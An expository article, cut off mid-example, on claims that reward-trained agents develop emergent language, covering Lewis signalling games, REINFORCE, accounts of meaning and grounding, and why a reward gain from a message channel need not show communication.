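# Pitfalls in Claims of Emergent Language Between Reward-Trained Agents

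## How do learning agents come to send each other messages?

In emergent communication, artificial agents learn from reward to use a message channel whose symbols have no meanings given in advance. An agent is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes in observations and chooses actions. Researchers give two or more agents a task that none of them can do alone, because one agent has information that another needs, and let them pass symbols to each other. After many thousands of attempts, the agents often do the task well, and the symbols seem to follow rules. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a language has emerged, meaning that the agents' system of symbols has features such as stable word meanings or composition (the meaning of a whole expression follows from the meanings of its parts). Researchers have disputed since about 2017 whether the experiments support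 this stronger claim, and much of the dispute is about how the agents learn.

### Lewis's signalling game

The simplest model of the situation is a two-player game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. The sender observes the state of the world and sends a message. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and picks an act. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, describes the smallest version. The world is in one of two equally likely states, s0 or s1; the sender has two messages, m0 and m1; and the receiver has two acts, a0 and a1. Both players get a reward of 1 if the receiver does a0 in state s0 or a1 in state s1, and 0 otherwise, so they have no reason to mislead each other.

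A protocol is the pair of rules by which the sender chooses messages and the receiver responds to them. Two protocols in this game earn the full payoff of 1 every time:

| | In state s0 | In state s1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A | sender emits m0, receiver does a0 | sender emits m1, receiver does a1 | 1 |
| Protocol B | sender emits m1, receiver does a0 | sender emits m0, receiver does a1 | 1 |

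Nothing in the game favours message A over message B. Skyrms (2008) points out in *Signals* that exchanging the two messages in both players' rules leaves the payoffs unchanged, and that this symmetry makes the meaning of a signal purely conventional in Lewis's model. If we exchange them in the sender's rule alone, every act is wrong and the payoff falls to 0. A receiver that ignores the messages and always does a0 is right half the time, so agents must score above one half to support any claim of communication in this game.

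According to *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Lewis assumed that the players choose their rules rationally and have common knowledge of their situation. Skyrms replaced rational choice with evolution or very simple learning, and the learning version needs only urns and balls. The sender has one urn for each state, holding balls marked m0 and m1, and the receiver has one urn for each message, holding balls marked a0 and a1. Each urn starts with one ball of each kind. In every round, the sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state and sends the message marked on it. The receiver then draws at random from the urn for that message and performs the act marked on the ball. Both players put their balls back, each adding a copy if the act was right.

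Suppose that in the first round the state is s0, the sender draws m0, and the receiver draws a0. Both add a ball. The sender will now choose m0 in state s0 with probability 2/3, and the receiver will answer m0 with a0 with probability 2/3. In state s1, m0 now leads to the right act with probability 1/3, while m1 still does so with probability 1/2. This one lucky round has tilted the system towards Protocol A, and a different one could have tilted it towards B. Skyrms cites a proof that in this smallest game the process reaches one of the two perfect protocols with probability one. The proof covers only two equally likely states. Larger games also have stable pooling protocols, in which one message serves for several states.

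### How much a message tells

Both sides of the later dispute rely on a quantity called mutual information. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and its unit is the bit, the amount that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Between states S and messages M it is

I(S; M) = Σ P(s, m) · log₂ [ P(s | m) / P(s) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state and a message, P(s, m) is the probability that the pair occurs, P(s) is the probability of the state before anyone sees the message, and P(s | m) is its probability afterwards.

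Under Protocol A, each state has probability 1/2 before the message and one state is certain after it, so each pair that ever occurs contributes log₂ 2 = 1, and the total is 1 bit. If the sender picks messages at random, the message doesn't change the probabilities, so every logarithm is 0 and so is the total. If the sender follows Protocol A three times out of four and emits the other message the rest of the time, the sum is 0.75 · log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 · log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits, which is less than a fifth of what a perfect sender conveys.

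Protocol B also scores 1 bit, because the formula gives the same score to any regular relation, regardless of which message goes with which state. Skyrms adds a more awkward case, in which the sender is perfectly regular and the receiver consistently chooses the wrong act. The messages then carry the maximum information about both the state and what the receiver will do, but both players earn nothing.

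### The referential game

Machine-learning researchers adapted Lewis's design into the referential game, in which the sender sees a target and the receiver must pick it out using the sender's message. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, ran one of the first versions with deep networks. They used 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, with 100 photographs of each. Each game draws one photograph from each of two concepts and marks one of the two photographs as the target. The sender sees both photographs, knows which is the target, and sends a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and picks one. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if it is the target and 0 otherwise.

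In Lewis's terms, the pair of pictures with its marked target is the state, the symbol is the message, and pointing is the act. This game differs from Lewis's because the number of possible picture pairs is enormous but the receiver still has only two options. A single bit per game, if it is the right bit, is therefore enough for a perfect score, so the agents don't need 463 words to win.

### What reward training does

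Each agent has a policy, which gives a probability to every output it could produce in a given situation. Before training the network's weights are random numbers, so the sender's symbols bear no useful relation to the pictures and the receiver points more or less blindly. Training consists of letting the agents play and adjusting the weights after each batch of games. The usual method is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, which changes the sender's weights in the direction

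R · ∇ log π(m | s),

where π(m | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the symbol m in situation s, R is the reward, and ∇ log π(m | s) is the change of weights that would make this choice more likely. Put plainly, the algorithm makes whatever the agent has just done more probable, in proportion to the reward that followed. The receiver's weights change by the same rule, with its pointing in place of the symbol.

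Suppose the sender has two symbols, each with probability 0.50, and computes these probabilities from two scores, with each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. With a step size of 1, a win after the first symbol raises that symbol's score by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5, which raises the first symbol's probability to about 0.73. A loss with reward 0 leaves the scores unchanged. In practice, researchers often subtract a running average of past rewards from the current reward before updating, so that a worse-than-usual result lowers the chosen symbol's probability.

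The two agents share a single numerical reward. It includes no term for honesty, consistency or resemblance to human words, and it does not show which agent was at fault when a game goes wrong. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) describes why this makes communication hard to learn. A useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise, training discourages the sender from sending that message again. Useful sending and useful receiving therefore have to arise together, which seldom happens through random exploration.

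No symbol has a meaning at the start of training. To the receiver's network, symbol 7 out of 100 is a list of a hundred numbers with a 1 in the seventh place and 0 everywhere else, and the weights attached to the seventh place are as random as those attached to the eighth. Renumbering the whole vocabulary before training would not change how well the agents are likely to do. Lazaridou and Baroni's survey of the field, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), defines emergent communication by the fact that its symbols begin with neither meanings nor rules of use and acquire both through play.

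### The claims of 2016 and 2017

Within about a year, five groups published experiments that framed the later debate. The experiments' methods differ more than their common label suggests, and most did not rely on REINFORCE.

In May 2016, Foerster and colleagues trained agents on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch, and the prisoners go free if one of them correctly announces that all have been there. The switch lets each prisoner leave a one-bit message for the next. The agents received 1 for a correct announcement and −1 for a false one. One training method rewarded each agent for its own choices, using Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action. In the other, the networks passed each other real-valued messages during training, and the receiver's error signal flowed back through the channel to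 correct the sender directly. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, separately trained networks using the first method did no better than agents without a channel. The group also had agents describe handwritten digits to each other one bit at a time, and the second method produced a binary code for the digits. They said that communication protocols had emerged, and described composition and conversation as problems still to be solved.

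Lazaridou and colleagues went further in December of that year. They trained agents to play their referential game with REINFORCE, and the agents picked the right picture in 99 to 100% of test games. The sender used between 2 and 58 different symbols, depending on its architecture and the form of the picture data. To see what the symbols stood for, the researchers grouped the concepts by the symbol the sender used most often for each. They then computed the groups' purity, the share of concepts that belong to their group's most common category, such as mammal or weapon. Purity ranged from 19 to 46%, always well above what random assignment would give. The researchers concluded that the agents had developed a language whose symbols capture general conceptual properties of the objects. Another team cast doubt on this interpretation when it found that such agents could play nearly as well on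 pictures of random noise.

Two papers followed in March 2017. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a world of 64 objects that varied in shape, colour and style, with four options for each. An answering agent saw the object, and a questioning agent had to name two of its attributes after two rounds of one-symbol questions and answers. The questioner had three symbols and the answerer four. After training with table-based Q-learning, the questioner used X to ask for colour, Y for shape and Z for style, and the answerer replied to X with 1 for purple, 2 for green, and so on. The researchers called this the "automatic emergence of grounded language", where grounded means that the symbols connect to things in the world. However, they had chosen these vocabulary sizes through pilot runs. With 64 or more answer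 symbols, the answerer gave every object its own symbol and ignored the question, so the result depended a good deal on the limits the researchers set.

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) put agents in a simulated two-dimensional space with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting a certain other agent to go to a certain landmark, and all could emit symbols from a vocabulary of up to 20. Because the simulation was differentiable, the researchers could compute how each weight affected the reward instead of estimating it by trial and error. They also rewarded agents for guessing the others' goals from their messages and for keeping the vocabulary small. On test runs, the average score (0 being the best) rose from −0.92 without a communication channel to −0.39 with one. Separate symbols appeared for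 actions, landmarks and agents, and the researchers reported a compositional language with "a defined vocabulary and syntax". The paper's transcripts use words such as GOTO and GREEN, but the researchers assigned these afterwards to symbols that had only numbers.

The last of the five papers, Havrylov and Titov's *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, appeared in May 2017. It used a much harder referential game, in which the receiver had to find the target among 127 other photographs, so a random guess would succeed less than 1% of the time. The sender saw only the target, and its messages were strings of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. Havrylov and Titov compared REINFORCE with a technique that lets the error signal pass approximately through discrete symbols, and REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates. Their best-known result is a communication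 success rate of 95.65%. They wrote that the agents had invented a language, with several ways of phrasing the same content and a hierarchical code. In the messages they inspected, those beginning with symbol 5747 went with pictures of animals, and longer shared beginnings went with narrower kinds, such as a type of bear.

Later that year, four of the five researchers behind the question-and-answer experiment returned to almost the same game. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) reported that the agents nearly always solved it with protocols that were not compositional and that people could not interpret, unless the designers restricted the agents severely. The more ambitious wording is still in use. For example, *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), on agents that forage together, has "Emergent Language" in its subtitle.

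### Four claims in one sentence

The statement that a language has emerged between trained agents usually contains four claims, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the agents use the channel, meaning that the receiver's behavior depends on which message arrives. In a pure referential game, a high score is close to proof of this, because the receiver has no other information about which object is the target. A high score is much weaker evidence when the agents can also move around and see each other.

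Another claim is that the messages carry information, meaning that their mutual information with the state, or with something else the sender observes, is above zero. A receiver can ignore even perfectly informative messages, so this is different from showing that the receiver uses them, though the two are easy to confuse.

A third claim is that a symbol stands for something definite, as "dog" stands for dogs. A symbol can carry information without doing so. Havrylov and Titov, for example, could find no category that the pictures had in common when the symbol 5747 came third in a message instead of first.

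The strongest claim is that the agents' messages form a language. This would require at least that symbols keep their meanings from one use to the next and combine into new messages that a receiver can understand the first time it sees them. The five papers offer some evidence of this, mostly examples and tables of symbols interpreted by the agents' own designers.

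## What would it take for a message to mean something?

Whether a symbol stands for something definite depends partly on what meaning is, and no account of meaning is generally accepted. Philosophers, biologists and roboticists have proposed several, each with its own test. These tests mostly give the same result for people talking to each other, but different results for very simple systems, such as two small networks passing numbered symbols. Researchers who study such networks borrow from all of the accounts and do not always state which one they are using.

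### Convention

Lewis's signalling game comes from *Convention* (1969), in which he defended the idea that words have their meanings by convention. He started from Paul Revere's lantern code, an example that Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) also use in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston was to hang one lantern if the British came by land and two if by sea. Revere would see the lanterns and prepare the right defence. One lantern meant "by land" because the sexton's rule for hanging lanterns fitted Revere's rule for responding to them. The opposite code would have worked just as well, but neither man could do better by changing his own rule while the other kept his, which makes the two rules a Nash equilibrium.

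This gives us a test. The players should lose something if we change only one player's rule, but nothing if we change both rules to match. The first half is needed because useless arrangements can also be stable. Suppose the sexton always hung one lantern and Revere always made the same all-purpose preparation. That is also an equilibrium, but the sexton could hang lanterns at random and lose nothing. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* notes that the philosopher Simon Huttegger therefore ties linguistic meaning to strict equilibria, in which any player who changes their rule alone ends up worse off.

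Lewis assumed that the players in a convention are rational and well informed. A network that starts from random weights has no beliefs about its partner, so under that assumption it cannot take part in a convention. Most of Lewis's successors have followed Skyrms in dropping the assumption. Planer and Godfrey-Smith name four processes that can keep a signalling arrangement stable: natural selection, reinforcement learning, imitation of successful behaviour, and rational choice. Reward training is a form of reinforcement learning, so conventionalists who drop Lewis's assumption can accept that trained agents have conventions.

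### Information

In *Signals* (2010), Skyrms sets a weaker requirement. On his account, a signal has content if it changes the probabilities of states of the world or of the receiver's acts, even if it benefits no one. Its content is the list of those changes.

Suppose two states are equally likely, and message m0 raises the probability of s0 from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of s1 then falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Skyrms measures each change by the logarithm that appears in the formula for mutual information:

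- for s0, log₂(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.85
- for s1, log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ −2.32

These two numbers are the content of m0. The amount of information it carries is their average, weighted by the probability of each state after the message. That comes to 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits, roughly half of what a perfect message would carry. A message that instead raised the probability of s1 to 0.9 would also carry 0.53 bits, but the two numbers in its content would be swapped.

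We can sometimes translate the list into a sentence. If there are four equally likely states and a message leaves only the second one possible, the list is −∞, 2, −∞, −∞, and the message amounts to "the state is the second one". Skyrms calls this special case propositional content. Our message m0 leaves every state possible, so the best translation is something like "nine to one for s0".

If a message gives odds of nine to one against state s1, s1 should still obtain on one occasion in ten. Those odds are not false just because the unlikely thing happened, though we might want to call the message false on that occasion. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, argues that Skyrms's account, like earlier ones based on information, cannot make sense of misrepresentation. He proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which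 each state has its own signal. Calcott, Pocheville and Griffiths (2020), in *Signals that make a difference*, argue that there is also a tension between how Skyrms talks about signalling networks and the quantity he measures.

### Success

A third group of philosophers looks at why senders and receivers keep using a signal. Ruth Millikan developed this approach in the 1980s, and the standard example is a monkey. When a vervet monkey sees a snake it makes a particular sound, and the other monkeys stand on their hind legs and look down at the ground. The habit has been useful on the occasions when there really was a snake, so the content of the sound is "Snake!", even if most of the calls are false alarms. (Whether "Look down!" would be an equally good translation is a further puzzle.)

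Nicholas Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, the three philosophers behind *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, made this idea exact for Lewis's game. They call the result functional content and calculate it in four steps:

1. Check that some process of selection or learning is holding the players' rules at an equilibrium. If not, the messages have no functional content.
2. Check that the receiver responds to this message differently from at least one other message.
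3. Work out the baseline, which is each player's average payoff if the receiver ignored all messages and made the best of it. Keep only the states in which the sender emits the message and both players earn more than their baselines.
4. Weight each player's gain over the baseline in those states by how likely the state is given the message, taking the smaller gain where the players differ, and scale the results so that they add up to one.

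Suppose the 0.9 message from earlier comes from a sender whose camera misreads the state one time in ten, and the sender cannot do better. Both players earn 1 when the act fits the state, and without messages they would earn 0.5 on average. When the receiver answers m0 with a0, they earn 1 in s0 and nothing in s1, so only s0 remains after the third step. On this account, m0 means "s0" and is false one time in ten.

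The two accounts can also differ when neither agent makes a mistake. One of the paper's cases has three equally likely states but only two messages. The sender uses the first message for both s1 and s2, and the receiver responds with an act that yields a payoff of 7 in s1 and 4 in s2. If the receiver ignored the messages and always chose its best single act, the average payoff would be 4, so the first message brings no gain in s2. Its informational content is "s1 or s2", but its functional content is "s1". Researchers often give agents fewer symbols than there are things to describe, so similar cases are common.

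Functional content is harder to establish than information because we need to know the payoffs and that the agents' behavior has settled. Messages between agents halfway through training therefore have no functional content, however regular they are.

### Signals and cues

Biologists distinguished messages from mere evidence long before anyone trained networks to communicate. A mosquito finds a mammal partly by the carbon dioxide in its breath, but mammals don't breathe out in order to inform mosquitoes. Biologists call this kind of evidence a cue. The biologist John Maynard Smith defined a signal more strictly, and *John Maynard Smith's notion of animal signals* examines his definition. A signal must change another organism's behaviour to the benefit of the sender, it must have evolved for this function, and it must work because the receiver's response has evolved too.

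We can apply Maynard Smith's definition of a signal to artificial agents by replacing evolution with training. We can then use it to decide whether something is a signal, but not what the signal means. He assumed that animal signals convey meaning, but his definition does not specify what determines that meaning.

### A dictionary that defines words only by other words

The accounts so far assume that the sender can tell one state from another. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asks how symbols connect to the world in the first place. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner looks up the characters for "zebra" and finds the characters for "horse" and "stripes". Looking those up leads to more characters, without end. Codebreakers sometimes manage something similar with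 dead languages, but only because they already know another language and the world it describes. Learning a first language this way would be impossible.

Harnad argues that a computer program that handles symbols only by their shapes is in the same position as this learner. Its output may make sense to us, but we supply the meaning. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, a later paper that Harnad co-wrote, points out that the regress stops if the learner already knows enough of the words by other means, and examines how many words that would take.

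Harnad's solution builds symbols from the bottom up. The lowest level is internal copies of what the senses receive, which let the system judge whether two horses look alike. Above it are detectors for the features that separate horses from everything else, which let the system attach a name to horses. He suggested that neural networks could learn these detectors. Names can then be combined to define new ones, so anyone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who knows that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra on first seeing one.

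The sender in a referential game already has the lower part of this scheme, because its network connects photographs to symbols, so the dictionary problem doesn't apply to it in its original form. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains, Harnad aimed his argument only at programs that manipulate symbols by rules. The philosopher John Searle meant his Chinese room thought experiment to count against neural networks as well. In it, a man who knows no Chinese gives perfect Chinese answers by following instructions for rearranging the characters, and Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding.

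The sender usually has names but no way to combine them into statements. Harnad calls a collection of such names "an inert taxonomy", and he argues that a name a system reliably produces when it sees a horse is not yet a symbol with meaning. He proposes a formal test, which is whether explicit rules combine simple tokens into longer strings that can be interpreted systematically. He also proposes a behavioural test, which is whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. A referential game with one-symbol messages cannot pass the formal test, however well the agents score.

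### Steels's robots

Luc Steels, an AI researcher who worked with talking robots, thought this question had been answered. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) argues that the agents have to create both the categories and the words, which rules out earlier successes. Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid there, but its programmers had written the links between the words and the world. Robots that learn from labelled examples don't qualify either, since people choose the examples and supply the language.

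In one experiment, 20 agents took turns using robot bodies to play a naming game. In each game, two of them stood at a table with colour samples. The speaker picked a sample and looked for a colour category that fitted only that sample, creating a new category if necessary. It then named the category, inventing a word such as "wabado" if it had none. The hearer pointed to the sample it took the word to mean. After a success, both agents strengthened the link between the word and the category and weakened competing links. After a failure, they weakened the link they had used. The group settled on a shared vocabulary and eventually succeeded in almost every game. Agents that only practised telling colours apart, without naming them to each other, also learned to do so well, but their categories varied much more from agent to agent.

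Steels concludes that the symbol grounding problem has been solved, and he offers the rising success rate as the "objective test". His experiment is a referential game with a different learning rule, so his claim matters for later work. But he requires a body with sensors, which agents that receive ready-made pictures lack.

In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) objects to the word "success", asking "'success' to whom?" The programmers decide what counts as success and set the machines up to reach it, so he thinks the meaning still comes from outside. He adds that a model of lactation doesn't produce milk. The objection applies equally to networks that learn from a reward researchers wrote.

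It is incomplete, though, because Müller also rejects the strictest alternative. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo demanded that a solution use no meaning that is built in or supplied from outside. Müller replies that symbols can have meaning only if there are right and wrong ways to use them, which requires goals, and the goals have to come from somewhere. Without goals, a robot that follows a wall is no closer to having meaningful symbols than a sunflower that follows the sun. The demand would also rule out how animal species came to have meaningful signals, since evolution supplied their goals. If an inherited goal does not disqualify the vervet's call, it is hard to see why a reward that researchers chose must disqualify an agent's message.

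Müller proposes separating an easy problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning does, in behaviour and function. The hard one is to explain how physical things come to mean anything at all, which for him includes the conscious experience of understanding. He lists Steels's work as an answer to the easy problem. The dispute about emergent language is almost entirely about the easy problem, because the experiments measure behaviour and the workings of networks.

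Harnad made a different complaint in *Language and the game of life*, a commentary on the colour experiments. He thinks the simulations contain the right components, "but they are put together wrongly". In his view, language evolved because it let people learn new categories by instruction, as with the zebra, instead of by trial and error, and not so that agents looking at the same objects could tell each other which one they had in mind. This is a serious objection to the referential game in general, since most versions only require agents to name one of several visible objects.

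### Four hard cases

The differences are easiest to see if we apply each test to the same four examples. In the first, a hunter follows a deer's footprints through snow. In the second, a country's drivers all keep to the right and never signal to each other. In the third, an agent emits one symbol before turning left and another before turning right, but its partner ignores them. In the fourth, two agents share a code that works perfectly between them but fails with any other agent.

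| Test | Footprints | Drivers | Message that nobody reads | Code of one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | No | Yes, but no message | No | Yes |
| Information | Yes | None between locals | Yes, about the sender's act | Yes, within the pair |
| Functional content | No | No message | No | Yes, once the rules settle |
| Signal or cue | Cue | Neither | Neither | Signal |
| Harnad's two tests | No | No | No | Only if the symbols combine and the agents are capable enough |
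| Steels's success test | No | No | No | Yes |

A deer's footprints carry a lot of information, perhaps more than most messages do. But they have no functional content, which requires both sides to gain. The deer gains nothing when a hunter reads its tracks, and their usefulness to hunters doesn't explain why deer leave them. Steels uses an older term, index, for a sign like this, which is connected by cause to what it indicates, whereas only convention connects a symbol to its object. Trained agents can produce indices too. When an agent walks towards its goal in view of its partner, its movement shows where it is going, whether or not it also sends messages.

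Drivers who all keep right pass Lewis's test for a convention, because anyone who switches sides alone will crash and everyone keeping left would work just as well. But they send no message. Planer and Godfrey-Smith distinguish fitting an act to a state of the world, as Revere did, from fitting one agent's act to another's, which is all the drivers do. If everyone already knows the rule, the sight of a car on the right changes no probabilities and carries 0 bits. A traveller who doesn't know the country's rule, and gives each side a probability of 0.5, learns 1 bit from the first car, but that car is a cue rather than a message. Two trained agents can settle into a similar habit while the channel between them has no effect, and their score will look the same as if they had talked.

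In the third case, the accounts contradict each other directly. If left and right turns are equally common, the unread symbols carry a full bit about what the sender will do next, which Skyrms counts as content. But the receiver does the same thing whatever arrives, so the symbols have no functional content and fail the second step. They also fail the strict version of Lewis's test, since the sender could scramble them without losing anything. They aren't signals in Maynard Smith's sense, because they change nobody's behaviour. If the receiver later began to use them, they would become a cue at first, and signals only if training then shaped the sending as well.

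Whether a message in the private code means something depends on which agents we count. Lewis's account needs only two players, and the pair's code has functional content once training has settled. To calculate information, however, we have to choose a population. Suppose one pair uses m0 for s0 and another pair uses m0 for s1. Within each pair, m0 carries 1 bit. If we mix the messages of both pairs without recording who sent them, the probability of s0 is 0.5 both before and after m0, so m0 carries no information. Both calculations are correct, but someone who thinks a language belongs to a community will prefer the one that mixes the pairs.

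### One experiment, several descriptions

Two researchers can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the agents' messages mean anything. Planer and Godfrey-Smith trace part of the disagreement to an old division among theories of meaning. One tradition, which they associate with the philosopher Paul Grice, starts from what the sender is trying to communicate. The other, which they associate with Donald Davidson, starts from how the receiver interprets the sign. A researcher in the first tradition will look for patterns linking what a sender sees to the messages it sends, and may report a vocabulary. A researcher in the second will look at whether the messages change what the receiver does. If the receiver ignores a message, only the first researcher will find meaning in it.

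Recent work on trained networks also uses the word "grounding" in different senses. Bernard, Mickus and Takamura (2024), in *The Emergence of High-Level Semantics in a Signaling Game*, present a referential game as a study of symbol grounding. They tested whether messages described a kind of object, such as large red cubes, or details of one particular picture, by showing the receiver the sender's picture and another of the same kind. If the receiver couldn't tell which picture the message came from, the message was about the kind. This sense of grounding is close to Harnad's feature detectors. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, instead measure whether a word is easier for a model to predict when the matching thing appears in the scene. In their simplest setup the scene is itself a text, with separate tokens for "book" in the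 scene and "book" in speech. Harnad could object that this only connects one symbol to another. Wu, Ma and colleagues found similar results when they replaced the text with images.

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, try to make such differences explicit by having researchers declare their standard of meaning first. They tested an agent trained with REINFORCE to follow two-word commands on a ten-by-ten plane. The first word named a coloured landmark and the second a direction, so RED WEST meant one step west of the red landmark. The agent trained on six of the eight commands, and its interpretations of the single words were accurate to within 0.1 units. It succeeded on one of the two new commands but failed on RED WEST, ending 0.58 units from the target when the limit was 0.5. It would have succeeded if it had added its own interpretations of RED and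 WEST.

When Quigley and Maynard disabled the part of the network's processing that takes in the direction word, all seven successful commands failed, so the agent does use that word. They would not conclude that training had kept this mechanism because it helped the agent reach its targets, since an experiment on the finished agent can't show why training kept something. The agent can be fairly judged in three ways. On an informational account, it would count as having accurate words. A functional account would require evidence about its history. By Harnad's standard, its failure on RED WEST counts against it.

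Researchers also describe messages generously because people, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith suggest, are "enthusiastic sign-detectors" who readily see a sender and a receiver in cases that only partly fit. Harnad had noticed the same habit in experiments that taught apes to use signs. He suggested, perhaps not quite seriously, training both apes and computers in Chinese code so that researchers would be less tempted to read too much into the results. He doubted this would work, because the tasks were so simple that anyone could decode them. Emergent symbols start as bare numbers, which should offer the same protection, but researchers soon give them English names, as Mordatch and Abbeel did with GOTO and GREEN.

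## Does a higher reward show that the agents communicate?

Researchers usually infer that agents communicate when agents trained with a message channel earn more reward than agents trained without one. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) surveyed work on agents trained with deep reinforcement learning and found that every paper relied on the agents' success rate or on the gain in reward from adding a channel. Lowe and colleagues accept success as an adequate measure in a referential game, but call it a loose one when agents can also move around or affect each other.

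A higher reward with a communication channel does not by itself show that the agents communicate. Agents with the channel may do well for reasons unrelated to the content of their messages, and agents without it may do worse than a competent team could without communicating.

### What a receiver can score by ignoring every message

Take Lewis's game with two states again, but let s0 occur nine times in ten. A receiver that ignores the messages and always does a0 is right whenever the state is s0, so it scores 0.9. Someone who compares this with the 0.5 of a random guesser will see a large effect from a channel that does nothing. The right comparison is with the baseline from the calculation of functional content, the best average payoff without messages,

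B = max over a of Σ P(s) · u(s, a),

where P(s) is the probability of state s and u(s, a) is the payoff for doing act a in that state. Here B is 0.9, so even a perfect protocol can add only 0.1.

Messages can also lower the score. Suppose the sender emits the right message three times out of four, whatever the state. A receiver that obeys is right 75% of the time, while one that ignores the sender and always plays a0 is right 90% of the time. Obeying is better only if the sender is right more than 90% of the time. Because s0 is so common, the sender's mistakes in s0 outnumber its correct reports of s1, so when m1 arrives, the state is still s0 with probability 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075) = 0.75. The messages carry about 0.07 bits of information, but the best response to both of them is a0.

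This also affects what agents learn. An untrained sender is right about half the time, so the receiver earns the most by always choosing a0. The sender then earns the same reward whatever message it sends, so the reward doesn't train it to become more reliable.

### Habits, coin tosses and side channels

When agents can both act and send messages, their actions can be coordinated for reasons other than the content of the messages. We can call this coincidental coordination.

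The simplest way for agents to earn a high reward without communicating is to learn a convention, as drivers do when they all keep right. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players choose between an opera and a fight. If both choose the opera, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose the fight, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get 0. The agents could exchange messages before choosing. Their average reward was 1.5, but the messages carried no information about what the sender was about to do. The margin of error was 0.316, which is what we would see for one player if five of the ten runs had settled on the opera and five on the fight. Since each pair played the same game repeatedly, each agent could learn from experience what the other would choose.

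Agents can also use the messages as a coin toss that both see. Suppose both players go to the opera on heads and to the fight on tails. They always meet, and each earns 1.5 on average. Neither gains by ignoring the coin as long as the other follows it, and game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. A shared signal can even raise the players' total reward above that of any Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which a correlated equilibrium does so, with a total of 10.5.

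Now suppose the first player tosses a coin in private and sends the result as m0 or m1. The receiver reacts to the message, so the pair would fail to coordinate if we changed it in transit. The agents therefore use the channel, and Skyrms would grant the message some content, since the receiver can predict the sender's next action from it. But the sender has observed nothing that the receiver needed to know, and the pair could coordinate equally well by looking at a shared clock.

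Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, show how much such a clock can help. They simulated fisheries with up to 64 agents, each of which knew only its own past actions and rewards. If all the agents fish hard, the stock collapses. The researchers then showed every agent the same repeating sequence of arbitrary integers, unrelated to the fish. With a common signal, agents can learn to take turns or to leave the stock alone for a while. In the simulations, the agents' combined earnings rose by 258% on average, without any communication. If the researchers had added a message channel instead and seen the same gain, they could not have determined from the gain alone whether the messages were about fish. *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that uses this effect deliberately,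 sending a randomly chosen common signal to all the agents in a team.

Lowe and colleagues considered whether agents in one of their own games were using messages as a shared coin toss. They ruled this out because the agents' actions did not depend on the messages when the messages were random symbols.

A side channel is any way, other than messages, for one agent to learn what another knows or will do, such as seeing a partner walk towards its goal. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025), two agents on a six-by-six grid had to occupy two different goals, and each could send one bit per step. Both agents saw both positions and both goals throughout. They succeeded in 89.4% of games, and in 88.6% when the researchers froze every message at 0.

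Hill and colleagues took this drop as confirmation that the agents use the messages. But the drop was 0.8 points, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large if there were 1,000 test games in each condition. The agents achieved nearly all of their success without the messages, and the obvious explanation is that they watched each other. Hill and colleagues also found that one agent moved up three times as often after receiving 0 as after receiving 1 (13.54% against 4.53%). But both agents saw the same scene, so the message and the move could both depend on the scene without the message causing the move.

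### Why cutting the channel misleads

When Hill and colleagues deleted the messages after training, the small drop in performance was informative, but a large drop may not be. Networks are sensitive to the kind of input they were trained on, and Lowe and colleagues warn that setting messages to zero can make agents fail even if the messages never contained anything useful.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a receiver moves forward whenever the following score is above zero:

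x + 2 · (m₁ + m₂ + m₃) − 2.

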